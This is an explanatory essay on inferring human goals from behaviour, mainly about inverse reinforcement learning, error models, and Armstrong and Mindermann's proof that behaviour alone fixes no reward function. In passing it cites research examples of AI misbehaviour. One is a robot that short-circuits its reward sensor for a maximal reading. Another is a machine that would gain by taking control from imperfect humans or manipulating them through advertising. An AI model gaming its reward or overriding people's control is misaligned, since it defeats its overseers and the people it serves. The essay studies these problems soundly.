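# Whether modelling human mistakes solves goal inference or relocates the alignment problem

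## Inferring goals from human behaviour, and where mistakes enter

Goal inference, also called value learning or preference inference, means working out what a person wants by observing what they do or say. Economists have practised a version of it since the 1970s. It is useful in artificial intelligence because most of what people want from a machine is hard to write down as a score that the machine can maximise. Chess is easy to score, since a programmer can count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Nobody has a comparable score for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, let alone for planning a city, so engineers try to infer the score from people's behaviour.

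People make mistakes, such as giving in to temptation or acting on false beliefs. A system that treats every action as a sign of what a person wants will wrongly infer goals from these mistakes. To avoid this, it needs a way to identify which actions are mistakes. The dispute is over whether a record of the person's behaviour is enough to do that, or whether it also requires outside judgments about what the person values.

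### Policies, rewards and planners

The best-known family of methods for goal inference is inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL. Ordinary reinforcement learning begins with a reward function, which assigns a number to how much an agent values each state or action, and searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. IRL instead begins with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out three IRL algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), all of which assume that the behaviour is optimal.

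The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans use a car to illustrate IRL in an essay on what happens when the method starts from a wrong model of the person. The states are the car's possible positions and orientations, the actions are the signals a driver can send to the steering wheel and brake, and a model of the car's dynamics gives the state that follows each action. An expert drives while a recorder stores each state and the action the driver took in it. For each candidate reward function, the algorithm computes how a driver with that reward would drive and how probable that makes the recorded drive. It then gives more weight to the candidates that make the recording probable and less to the others.

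Predicting how a driver with a given reward would drive relies on an unstated assumption about the driver's competence. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this assumption explicit by defining three objects. A policy, π, describes what an agent does in every situation. A reward function, R, describes what the agent wants. A planner, p, is the function that turns a reward function into behaviour, including all of the agent's biases and limits. A planner and a reward function form a decomposition of a policy if p(R) = π.

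A chess beginner and a grandmaster both want to win, so they have roughly the same R but very different planners. A grandmaster who loses on purpose to cheer up a child has an excellent planner and an unusual R. An observer who sees only a losing move could explain it by a weak planner or by a wish to lose.

Nobody can write down a person's whole planner, so researchers describe part of it with an error model, an assumption about how the person's behaviour departs from what would best serve their goals. IRL always needs an error model, even if it is only the assumption that people make no errors.

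### Why anyone infers goals at all

A simpler way to use a record of human behaviour is to copy it. Imitation learning trains a system to do what the person did in each situation, and it needs neither a reward function nor an error model. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, researchers prefer to learn a reward when the system must outperform the person, when it must work in a new environment, or when people need to interpret what it has learned.

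A system that copies a driver perfectly also copies the driver's wrong turns. To do better, it has to depart from the driver's behaviour somewhere, and it needs an account of the driver's goal to know where.

A goal can carry over to new environments, while a policy ties behaviour to the circumstances in which it was observed. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), gives an economic example. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past behaviour contains almost no information about how Danes would act under a low tax. Economists used the choices Danish car owners made under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed what the same owners would do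 under other taxes. The survey also describes the largest published application of IRL that its authors know of, in which a team working with Google Maps data fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Even when everyone agrees on the error model, behaviour rarely identifies a single reward function. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since adding the same constant to every reward does not change which actions are best. More seriously, two reward functions can imply identical behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that behaviour does not determine a unique reward function, whichever model of behaviour one adopts. Observing the same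 person in several environments can partly solve this. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops methods for choosing the environments well. These approaches assume that the planner is known. Uncertainty about the planner is a separate problem, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observing the person in more environments need not remove it.

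### Boltzmann rationality

Perfect choice is a poor error model for a simple reason. People do different things on different days in what looks like the same situation, and an agent with one clear favourite would not. The usual repair is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options exponentially more often, with random errors. In symbols:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × V(a))

P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, and V(a) is the value of that option to them. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each term by the sum of the terms for all options makes the probabilities add up to 1.

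The number β (beta) controls how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to pick any option, whatever its value. As β grows, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. If two options differ in value by 1, the odds in favour of the better one are about 2.7 to 1 when β = 1 and about 20 to 1 when β = 3.

The formula is used in psychology and economics as well as in AI. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that it is the least committal distribution (the one with maximum entropy) for a person who on average gets within some fixed margin of the best available result. They also show that it applies to many kinds of behaviour. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen to stop it rather than let it carry on, so the formula can be used to infer something about the person's goals from a single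 button press. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports another justification, that finding the best option takes effort and people stop before they have found it, but argues that inferring human values accurately requires richer models.

Economists use the same formula but interpret the randomness differently. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person always picks the best option, so there are no mistakes. The choice looks random only because the observer cannot see everything that affects it, such as a sore knee or a friend's invitation. Both interpretations give exactly the same probabilities, so even in the simplest case an observer cannot tell from the choices alone whether they contain errors.

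Boltzmann rationality treats human errors as random and less likely the worse their consequences, so it cannot represent systematic mistakes. If a person repeatedly makes the same serious mistake, the formula can explain the repetition only as a long run of bad luck or as a preference. Rohin Shah, who has worked on learning human biases from behaviour, says in an interview with Daniel Filan that a Boltzmann model will tend to infer that people wanted whatever they systematically get wrong.

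Steinhardt and Evans give some everyday examples. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes people have full knowledge concludes that they wanted the walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, the algorithm concludes that they enjoy resetting them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives a more serious example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. Such failures are examples of misspecification, a mismatch between the error model used for inference and how people really decide.

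### Ten evenings

The following example shows how much the inferred goal depends on the error model. Suppose someone is free every evening and either watches television or exercises. In the long run, they watch television on 8 evenings out of 10 and exercise on the other 2.

Start with plain Boltzmann rationality and β = 1. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. According to the formula, that ratio equals exp(V(television) − V(exercise)). Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

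V(television) − V(exercise) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

The person values television more, by 1.39 units. Changing β changes the size of this gap but not its direction. The gap would be 0.69 with β = 2 and 2.77 with β = 0.5. Behaviour alone does not determine β. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating it requires calibrating against some reward already known from elsewhere.

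Now change the error model. Suppose that television has an immediate pull, because the sofa is near and the next episode starts by itself, and that this pull adds 2 to its appeal at the moment of choice without being part of what the person values. The person then chooses as if television were worth V(television) + 2. The same ratio of 4 now gives

V(television) + 2 − V(exercise) = ln 4,

so V(television) − V(exercise) ≈ −0.61. The person values exercise more, by 0.61 units, and on most evenings fails to act on it.

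To be useful, an assistant has to pick one of these conclusions. The stakes can be measured by regret, which is the value lost, under a given reward function, by following a policy other than the best one for it. In the table, the assistant is fully effective, so the person does what it recommends every evening.

| | No pull | Pull of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the person values more | Television, by 1.39 | Exercise, by 0.61 |
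| Predicted share of television evenings | 80% | 80% |
| Help that follows | More television | More exercise |
| Regret per evening with no assistant | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Regret per evening if this column is true and the assistant uses the other model | 1.39 | 0.61 |

In both columns the assistant with the wrong error model leaves the person worse off than no assistant at all.

More evenings of the same kind would not help distinguish the two models. A thousand of them would give a more precise estimate of the 80 per cent, but both models would still predict it. The record fixes only the sum of the gap and the pull, so for a pull of size k, the inferred gap is ln 4 − k. The conclusion reverses when k exceeds 1.39, and k cannot be determined from the list of evenings.

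Models are usually chosen by how well they predict, but accuracy can be a weak guide to goals even when the models' predictions differ. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task for the sake of something important on day 100. A model on which this person simply likes boring tasks is right 99 per cent of the time. In the television example, the two models are equally accurate, but they differ about evenings that nobody has recorded. If the pull vanished and β stayed at 1, the pull model implies exercise on about 65 per cent of evenings, while the plain model still implies 20 per cent. How much such evidence could settle is disputed.

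Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *From Observation to Intervention* for people who learn from experience. Their user learns which options give good outcomes by trying them repeatedly. A biased user misperceives good and bad outcomes at fixed rates. For every such user there is an unbiased user, in a world with different payoffs, whose choices follow exactly the same probabilities however long anyone watches. An observer who sees only the choices, and gives both users the same starting beliefs, can do no better than guess which user they are watching. The proof covers passive watching and a fixed bias. It remains open whether watching could reveal confirmation bias, where the distortion depends on what the user already believes.

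The arithmetic of the ten evenings is also used to train today's chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score the answers they prefer higher. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that the standard method links choices to scores by the Boltzmann formula, usually with one fixed β for every rater. So if raters choose a confident answer over a careful one 8 times in 10, then with β = 1 the confident answer scores higher by ln 4, whether it was better or merely more appealing.

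Armstrong and Mindermann argue that justifying the choice of one error model over the other takes a normative assumption, a premise about what a person values, or what counts as rational for them, that observation alone does not establish. On this view, modelling human error moves the problem of aligning AI with human values without solving it. A second view is that simplicity, together with fuller evidence about people than a record of how they spend their evenings, can separate the pull on their behaviour from what they value. A third is that large language models already contain the judgments needed to tell a lapse from a preference, because they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Other proposals aim to help people without dividing their behaviour into values and errors.

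## The argument that an error model only moves the problem

The two models of the television evenings disagree about evenings that nobody recorded. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay on the website Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines an observer with no such gaps in the record. He gives the observer unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. For the person with the television, the table would cover every evening they could face, including those when the sofa is broken or a friend asks whether they watch too much. The observer only has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes the difficulties of collecting data and computing with it, but he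 still considers it wide open.

### From prediction to imitation

An observer with the table can predict the person perfectly, and so can imitate them perfectly. Christiano points out that accuracy makes only imitation possible. An assistant that follows the table will turn the television on 8 evenings out of 10, as the person would have done alone.

Only an error model specifies where the assistant should depart from the table to do better. It identifies which parts of the person's behaviour to discard and, by implication, which to keep. This is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" of goal inference.

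Predictive accuracy cannot identify the error model, even with the full table. Suppose the table confirms the pull model's forecast that the person exercises on 65 per cent of evenings once the sofa and the self-starting episodes are gone. That result refutes the plain model, but it is consistent with a third model, in which the person values the pleasure of lying on the sofa in front of the next episode, so television there is worth 2 more to them than television elsewhere. The third model and the pull model make the same predictions for every evening in the table. They differ only over whether the 2 is an error or something the person values, which the table does not record.

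Asking the person does not solve this problem, because the table already contains their answers. It may show that they would tell a friend who runs marathons, "I wish I exercised more." The observer still has to judge whether that is a settled wish or a polite concession.

The record of the ten evenings fixed only the sum of the pull and the gap in value, so anyone who knew one could work out the other. An error model therefore moves the problem in the sense that stating the pull also states what the person values.

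Moving the problem would still be worthwhile if errors were easier to describe than values, but Christiano doubts that they are. Current error models, such as Boltzmann rationality, are very simple, whereas human decisions come from a complicated set of interacting processes shaped by evolution. He thinks a principled answer to what the brain optimises would most likely be something like "reproductive success", which is no use to an assistant. Cognitive science might one day supply a better answer, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question is badly defined. He thinks describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals may be no easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

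This part of the argument is a judgment about difficulty, and Christiano does not apply it to narrow domains, where people act almost rationally and a simple error model is nearly right. Goal inference therefore works for driving from one place to another, but he does not expect it to work for designing a city or running a company. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a mathematical study of which errors in a behaviour model IRL can tolerate, similarly concludes that nobody can realistically remove all ambiguity and misspecification from IRL, except possibly in very narrow domains. Christiano still calls goal inference a particularly promising approach to AI safety. Ordinary progress in AI will improve prediction, so he is concerned with the part of goal inference that this progress will not deliver. His own later work instead tries to define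 a person's values through a process of deliberation.

### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that perfect prediction leaves the question open, which Christiano does not. One version of their paper is titled *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018), and the machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted the final version later that year. Like Christiano, they assume the observer knows the person's policy π completely, so it would learn nothing from watching longer. The world has finitely many states and actions, and the person always does the same thing in a given state. Every reward lies between −1 and 1. The observer looks for a decomposition of π.

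Their Theorem 1 shows that any reward function can appear in such a decomposition. For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Complete knowledge of a person's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.

Suppose someone always picks television over exercise. There is one situation with two actions, and the policy is "television". The table lists five of the decompositions that reproduce this policy.

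| Planner | Reward for television | Reward for exercise | What would serve the person better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Television |
| Picks the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Exercise |
| Picks television whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Adds a pull of 1 to television, then picks the higher | 0 | 0.6 | Exercise |
| Reverses the sign of both rewards, adds a pull of 1 to television, then picks the higher | 0 | −0.6 | Television |

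The first three rows are degenerate decompositions, which fit the policy perfectly but don't sensibly describe what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build all three for any policy.

The greedy decomposition gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and pairs this with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It implies that people never make mistakes, so a man who drops his phone in a canal must have wanted to drop it there. The anti-greedy decomposition reverses both the reward and the planner, so the person always does what they most want to avoid. In the indifferent decomposition, the person wants nothing and their behaviour is a fixed set of reflexes.

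The fourth row is the kind of account that a friend might give, in which the person values exercise and the television gets the better of them. The fifth row is its negation. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function it receives and then proceeds as p would, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows at once that

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

So every sensible decomposition (p, R) has a partner (−p, −R) that predicts the same behaviour but attributes the opposite wishes to the person. In the fifth row, the person prefers television, aims for the option they like less, and ends up with television anyway because of the pull. This account is bizarre, but it fits the policy as well as the friend's does.

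This ambiguity differs from the two kinds that remain even when the planner is known, which Amin and Singh (2016) call representational and experimental in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Representational ambiguity is harmless because it concerns only the units of reward. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Observing behaviour in more environments can reduce experimental ambiguity, and Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a small number to remove it completely.

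Their proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment. Without that assumption, the observer can still pair any reward function with a planner that fits the agent's behaviour in a new environment. New evidence eliminates particular decompositions, as the 65 per cent of exercise evenings eliminated the plain model, but every reward function remains part of some decomposition that fits.

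Even Amin and Singh have to exclude constant reward functions by definition, requiring an algorithm to succeed only when the agent's reward is not constant. A reward function that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any agent in any number of environments. The restriction is reasonable, but the researchers have to assume it because no experiment on the agent could support it.

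The same holds for successful attempts to infer rewards from biased behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss work by Evans and colleagues, who recovered the biases and some of the preferences of simulated agents choosing where to eat. The method chose among only six planners, none of them anti-rational, so Armstrong and Mindermann find it unsurprising that the inference worked. Some ambiguity still remained, since one result was that either the agent's choices were very noisy or the agent was naive about its own future temptations. Armstrong and Mindermann are not criticising the short list, because their own theorem implies that the inference could not have begun without one.

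### What a wrong guess can cost

The table suggests that reward functions that fit the same behaviour can lead to different help, so an observer may need to do more than find one that fits. Regret measures how large the difference can be.

Suppose the assistant decides how the person who always watches television will spend the evening, and it always chooses television. If exercise is actually worth 1 to the person and television −1, the person gets −1 when they could have had 1. This is a regret of 2, the largest possible when rewards lie between −1 and 1. Always choosing exercise carries the same risk, because the true rewards might be the other way round. By Theorem 1, the assistant cannot rule out either possibility, however well it knows the person's habits.

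If the assistant tosses a fair coin, the person receives 1 half the time and −1 half the time, whichever option is worth 1, for an average of 0 and a regret of 1. If the assistant instead recommends television with probability q, its regret is 2q when exercise is the better option and 2(1 − q) when television is. The larger of these two numbers is smallest at q = 1/2, where both equal 1. A fair coin therefore achieves the best guarantee available, half the maximum regret, without the assistant having observed the person at all.

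The general theorem follows the same pattern. Write V*(R) for the most reward that any policy can obtain under R, and V(R) for what the assistant's policy obtains. Reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of the total, so V(−R) = −V(R). The assistant's regret under R and its regret under −R then add up to

[V*(R) − V(R)] + [V*(−R) + V(R)] = V*(R) + V*(−R).

The sum of the two regrets does not depend on the assistant's policy. It equals the regret of the worst possible policy under R, because the worst policy for R is the best one for −R. At least one of the two regrets is therefore at least half the sum. For the R that makes this sum largest, this means no policy can guarantee a regret below half of the worst that any policy could incur.

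Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had proved a bound of this form before Armstrong and Mindermann did. Their 2017 paper, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved it for a machine whose reward signal may be faulty. Their theorem also covers policies that act at random, including the coin, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann consider only deterministic policies. In one example from the 2017 paper, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. If any fault is possible, the robot cannot rule out that the high reading is correct and the reward for baking cakes is corrupt. A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper objected that their regret theorem added little to this earlier one, with the planner taking the place of the faulty sensor, and urged them to put more emphasis on their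 results about simplicity.

Both theorems concern the worst case over reward functions, including those for wishes nobody has. An assistant that was 95 per cent sure its user valued television would expect to do well by recommending television, whatever the worst-case guarantee. But the user's behaviour alone could not justify that confidence. By Bayes' rule, evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses only when it is more likely under one than the other. Behaviour is equally likely under all decompositions of the policy that produced it, so observing it leaves their relative odds unchanged.

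Everitt and colleagues do not find their theorem surprising, since allowing every possible fault removes any connection between the signal and the true reward. They get positive results by assuming that designers can vouch that certain states are free of corruption and can give an upper bound on the number of corrupt states among the rest. The equivalent for people would be a set of situations in which someone vouches that the person acts without error. The theorem allows this and implies only that the vouching must come from outside the record.

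### Whether simplicity can choose

The most original part of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is their argument that Occam's razor does not rule out the planner in the proof of Theorem 1, even though that planner looks contrived. When rival explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. The same preference lets machine learning work despite most theorems of this type, because real data comes from structured processes that simple hypotheses tend to capture.

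They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a million random digits have high complexity because no program can do much better than list them. An observer with a simplicity prior halves the prior probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit in its shortest program.

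The measure depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible decomposition of a particular person, which would then count as extremely simple. To exclude this, Armstrong and Mindermann require the language to be reasonable, meaning that each of a few basic operations takes at most some small number of bits, c. One of these operations runs a planner on a reward function to obtain a policy. Others turn a policy into one of the degenerate decompositions, which takes only a few lines of code. For the greedy decomposition, the reward program runs the policy and outputs 1 if it returns the action in question and 0 otherwise.

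Write K for Kolmogorov complexity. Any decomposition (p, R) yields the policy by running p on R, so the policy cannot be much more complex than the decomposition:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

Wrapping the policy then yields each degenerate decomposition:

K(degenerate) ≤ K(π) + c.

Putting the two together,

K(degenerate) ≤ K(p, R) + 2c.

This holds for every decomposition of the policy, including the simplest one, so the degenerate decompositions are within 2c bits of the minimum. They are this close because any decomposition has to contain enough information to reproduce everything the person does, and the degenerate ones contain almost nothing else.

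Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible decomposition, (p, R), from its negation, (−p, −R). Inserting a minus sign adds little to a program's length, so the complexities of the two differ by a small constant at most. For example, a program that picks the largest of a list of numbers is about as long as one that picks the smallest. An observer who considers the two decompositions equally likely has no reason to prefer any action over another, because the expected reward of every action is half of R plus half of −R, which is zero.

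Armstrong and Mindermann consider several repairs. One is to penalise slow programs as well as long ones, but this need not exclude the greedy decomposition. A simple greedy planner must run the whole policy once for each available action to find the best one, but a planner that can read the reward function's source code can detect that it contains the policy, run the policy once and return the answer. Another repair limits the complexity of the reward function alone, which the indifferent decomposition satisfies because its reward is always zero. Limiting the planner's complexity alone favours the greedy decomposition. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three decompositions in their pure form, but one can divide the states into two groups and use the indifferent decomposition on one and the greedy decomposition on the other. They infer from these cases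 that no form of simplicity seems sufficient, though no theorem covers all the measures they did not try.

### The step that remains a conjecture

The proof shows that the degenerate decompositions have close to the minimum complexity. The argument against Occam's razor also requires the sensible decomposition's complexity to be well above that minimum, which the proof does not show.

The size of c matters. If c were 20 bits, a degenerate decomposition could be up to 40 bits longer than the simplest one. A 40-bit difference is tiny compared with the complexity of a human being, but under a prior that halves with each additional bit, it gives odds of about a trillion to one in favour of the simpler decomposition. So if the sensible decomposition were the simplest, a simplicity prior could still strongly favour it over the three degenerate ones without contradicting anything proved so far.

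Armstrong and Mindermann believe that a reasonable decomposition of a human policy is not close to the simplest one when complexity is measured in a reasonable language. They state this informally as Conjecture 9 in the final version.

Their case for it relies on information that a sensible decomposition contains and a policy lacks. In each state, one can take the immediate reward of the person's action and subtract the highest immediate reward available there. The difference is 0 in every state for the greedy and indifferent decompositions, and −1 in every state for the anti-greedy one. A few symbols describe either pattern. In the friend's account of the television evening the difference is −0.6, and a full account of the same person would have a different number for each of countless situations, depending on the temptation, how tired they are, and whether they are giving up something now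 for something later. A short program can compute all these numbers from the sensible decomposition. So if the numbers hold a great deal of information that the policy lacks, the sensible decomposition must hold it too, and must be correspondingly longer than the degenerate ones.

An earlier version of the paper presents this reasoning as a theorem but assumes the crucial point, that the numbers remain complex even for someone who already has the policy. The NeurIPS reviewer who had questioned the novelty of the regret bound called this assumption strong and unjustified, and noted that the paper set no upper limit on the constant that plays the part of c. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, and raised the paper's score after finding Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation of the assumption in their response convincing. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong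 claims about human behaviour without any experiment involving people.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the assumption would fail if there were a short recipe for inferring a person's mistakes from their behaviour. The sensible decomposition would then be little more complex than the policy and the recipe combined, so it would join the degenerate ones near the minimum complexity.

That recipe is very nearly a solution to Christiano's easy goal inference problem. Nobody has found one, which gives some support to the conjecture, though short programs can exist without anyone finding them. The conjecture is the weakest part of the case against simplicity, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a critic of the argument, challenges it. The equality between a decomposition and its negation does not depend on the conjecture. Even with a short recipe for locating errors, an observer who relied on simplicity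 alone would need another reason to think that people generally pursue what they want instead of avoiding it.

### Normative assumptions

An observer needs a normative assumption to get past the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann formally define this as an assumption that distinguishes between two decompositions that produce the same policy, by changing the probabilities the observer assigns to them before seeing any data.

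They illustrate this with a spelling bee contestant who is asked to spell "normative". The contestant gets as far as "N, O, A", curses, calls themselves an idiot, goes red and looks at the floor. Almost anyone watching would conclude that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly and failed. The greedy decomposition, in which the contestant wanted to misspell the word, then swear, then blush, fits the scene equally well. An observer can rule it out by assuming that expressions of shame and regret are evidence of what a person wants, as well as being behaviour. This assumption is almost irresistible, but recording more blushes would not test it, because every decomposition of the policy already predicts them.

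The assumption would be dangerous as an instruction, because a machine told to minimise shame might make people shameless. Armstrong and Mindermann want a few such premises, enough to rule out most of the unwanted decompositions without anyone labelling each instance of regret by hand. They add that simplicity becomes useful again once the premises are in place. Supposing that most episodes of shame mean roughly the same thing is simpler than interpreting each one separately, so a few premises can apply to a great many situations.

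An error model may shrink the problem as well as move it. For a single person on a single kind of evening, stating how strongly screens pull is equivalent to stating what that person values. But a premise about regret, or about the pull of screens in general, would apply to millions of people on billions of evenings, and stating it is far less work than stating what each of them values. How much the problem shrinks depends on whether a short list of premises is enough, and Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch what might go on the list.

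Later researchers have treated the theorem as a constraint on design. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) conclude that a method must either assume a model of behaviour or learn one from examples in which the reward is already known. They choose the second option and train a system to go directly from behaviour to reward without an explicit error model. They prove that with enough data this does as well as any method could, provided people behave the same way when the system is used as they did during training. In robotics the rewards are easy to know because the experimenter sets the task. To infer what a person wants from how they spend their evenings, somebody would first have to label examples with what the person really wanted, and those labels would contain the normative assumptions.

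The choice of decomposition also determines what counts as manipulation. A complete policy includes what people do after seeing a misleading advertisement, under the influence of a drug, or even after coercive brain surgery. Suppose a company's system shows manipulative advertisements and people buy the product. In one decomposition they remain rational and have come to want the product, while in another their wishes have not changed and the advertisements made them act against those wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a machine overrides a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret, as measured by that function.

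By this definition, a machine that fails to make people perfectly rational is also overriding them, because people who make mistakes already incur regret when left alone. Worse, a machine that knew the correct reward function and maximised it would gain by taking control away from anyone who pursued it imperfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann say this happens because their framework has no concept of mental integrity or self-determination. So even a perfect error model would leave open which errors a machine may correct, and by what means.

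### Behaviour, facts and values

Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of an argument David Hume made in the eighteenth century. Hume argued that statements about what is do not entail any statement about what ought to be, unless some premise connects the two. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the person's behaviour is the "is", the person's reward function is the "ought", and the connecting premise is an assumption about the planner.

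Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, applies Hume's point to all methods that learn values from data. When someone prefers one answer to another, the choice might express a deep ethical commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding of the options or an attempt to steer what the system does later, but the recorded choice is the same in each case. Researchers can reply that they assume a framework and use data only to fill in its details, for example by assuming that the person has a utility function and then estimating it. Spizzirri answers that this "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it", because the assumption is itself a normative commitment. He goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann, who assume that a reward function can represent what a person wants and ask only how to find it. His objection to that assumption rests on Isaiah Berlin's view that values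 such as liberty and equality have no common measure. Philosophers dispute this view, and no theorem about planners supports it.

The comparison with Hume is looser than it first appears. Hume's gap is between all facts and all values, while the gap in Theorem 1 is between a person's behaviour and what that person wants. What a person wants is arguably a psychological fact. If so, other facts about the person might reveal it, and the gap between behaviour and wants would not by itself be a gap between is and ought. The comparison is stronger for cases like the smoker who regrets each cigarette. A complete psychological description of the craving and the regret might still leave people arguing over which should count as what the smoker wants.

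Armstrong and Mindermann explore this possibility with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house with the cards on the table. Bob can beat her only with a pair of tens, which he is unlikely to have, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the tens. These two goals are exact opposites, but each leads her to call when paired with a reasonable way of judging Bob's hand.

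Alice's behaviour in this hand fits both explanations, but the process that produced her decision might show which is right. If she ran on a program that estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when it was above a half, she would seem to want the money. If the program estimated the chance from Bob's behaviour and called when it was below a half, she would seem to want Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that looking inside could help in this way, but they caution that anyone reading the program relies on the names of its variables. Somebody has to establish that the quantity labelled as the chance of winning represents it, and a brain has no labels. They also note that in practice people would find out by watching Alice play other hands, such as one in which she knew Bob's cards, but that doing so already relies on many normative assumptions about her.

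Those assumptions are the most hopeful part of their account. People routinely work out what others want, and they often agree about which actions were irrational, including their own. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this ability as noisy and imperfect but certainly not random. They find it extraordinary given the theorem, even though they consider it trivial in daily life. If behaviour alone cannot yield a reward function, people must bring normative assumptions to what they see, and if they reach similar conclusions, their assumptions must be similar. The practical programme is therefore to identify these shared assumptions and train a machine to sort actions into mistakes and choices as people do.

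The inference from agreement to shared premises is sound, but the shared premises may be wrong. A community with a common misconception about what is good for its members would agree just as readily. Most everyday agreement also concerns easy cases, such as whether someone meant to spill the coffee. People disagree considerably more about what is rational when it comes to careers, religion or smoking.

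## The reply that simplicity and fuller evidence can separate errors from values

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that degenerate decompositions are almost as simple as any decomposition can be, but they only conjectured that the sensible one is much more complex. Kokotajlo thinks their case for the conjecture is weak and would count just as heavily against using Occam's razor in physics. He also suspects that simplicity is not enough to work out what people want, but for different reasons.

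### The parallel with physics

Physicists explain the history of the universe using initial conditions, C, and laws, L, that determine what follows from them. If E is the whole sequence of events, then L(C) = E, which has the same form as p(R) = π. Kokotajlo builds degenerate pairs for this equation too. In one, the universe starts as an empty void and the laws produce all of E from it. In another, the initial conditions already contain all of E and the laws do nothing. Both pairs fit every observation, and both are nearly as simple as the simplest pair, because each can contain whatever short program generates E.

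The pair with the void would be useless for working out what might have happened. Suppose someone wants to know whether posting the nuclear launch codes on the internet would have led to a launch. The usual method is to change the conditions and run the same laws forward. But the void pair's laws produce E whatever the conditions are, so the pair implies that posting the codes would have changed nothing.

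Kokotajlo predicts that this argument against Occam's razor would not impress most philosophers of science, including those who agree with its conclusion. He therefore looks for the faulty step and finds it in the claim that the sensible pair must be more complex than the degenerate ones.

### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

His alternative, which he calls the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, is that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything a person does stores what they want and runs a flawed planner on it. Every degenerate pair must also contain a program for the policy, and this is the shortest one available. The indifferent decomposition would then consist of the person's real wants and real planner inside a wrapper that labels the person as wanting nothing. A search that tried programs in order of length would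 reach the real pair before the wrapped one.

This reply is compatible with what Armstrong and Mindermann proved about degenerate pairs, so their case against it depends on their informal arguments for the conjecture. One is that human irrationality is complicated. They cite an experiment on anchoring bias, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full decomposition would have to include the size of this effect for each person and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

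Kokotajlo accepts that this makes the sensible pair complex. But the policy contains the same irregularities, so every program that reproduces it has to be long. The sensible pair's length is a problem only if its rivals are shorter. The laws of physics would probably take at least a page of code, but that alone is no reason to think a search for the simplest theory could not find them.

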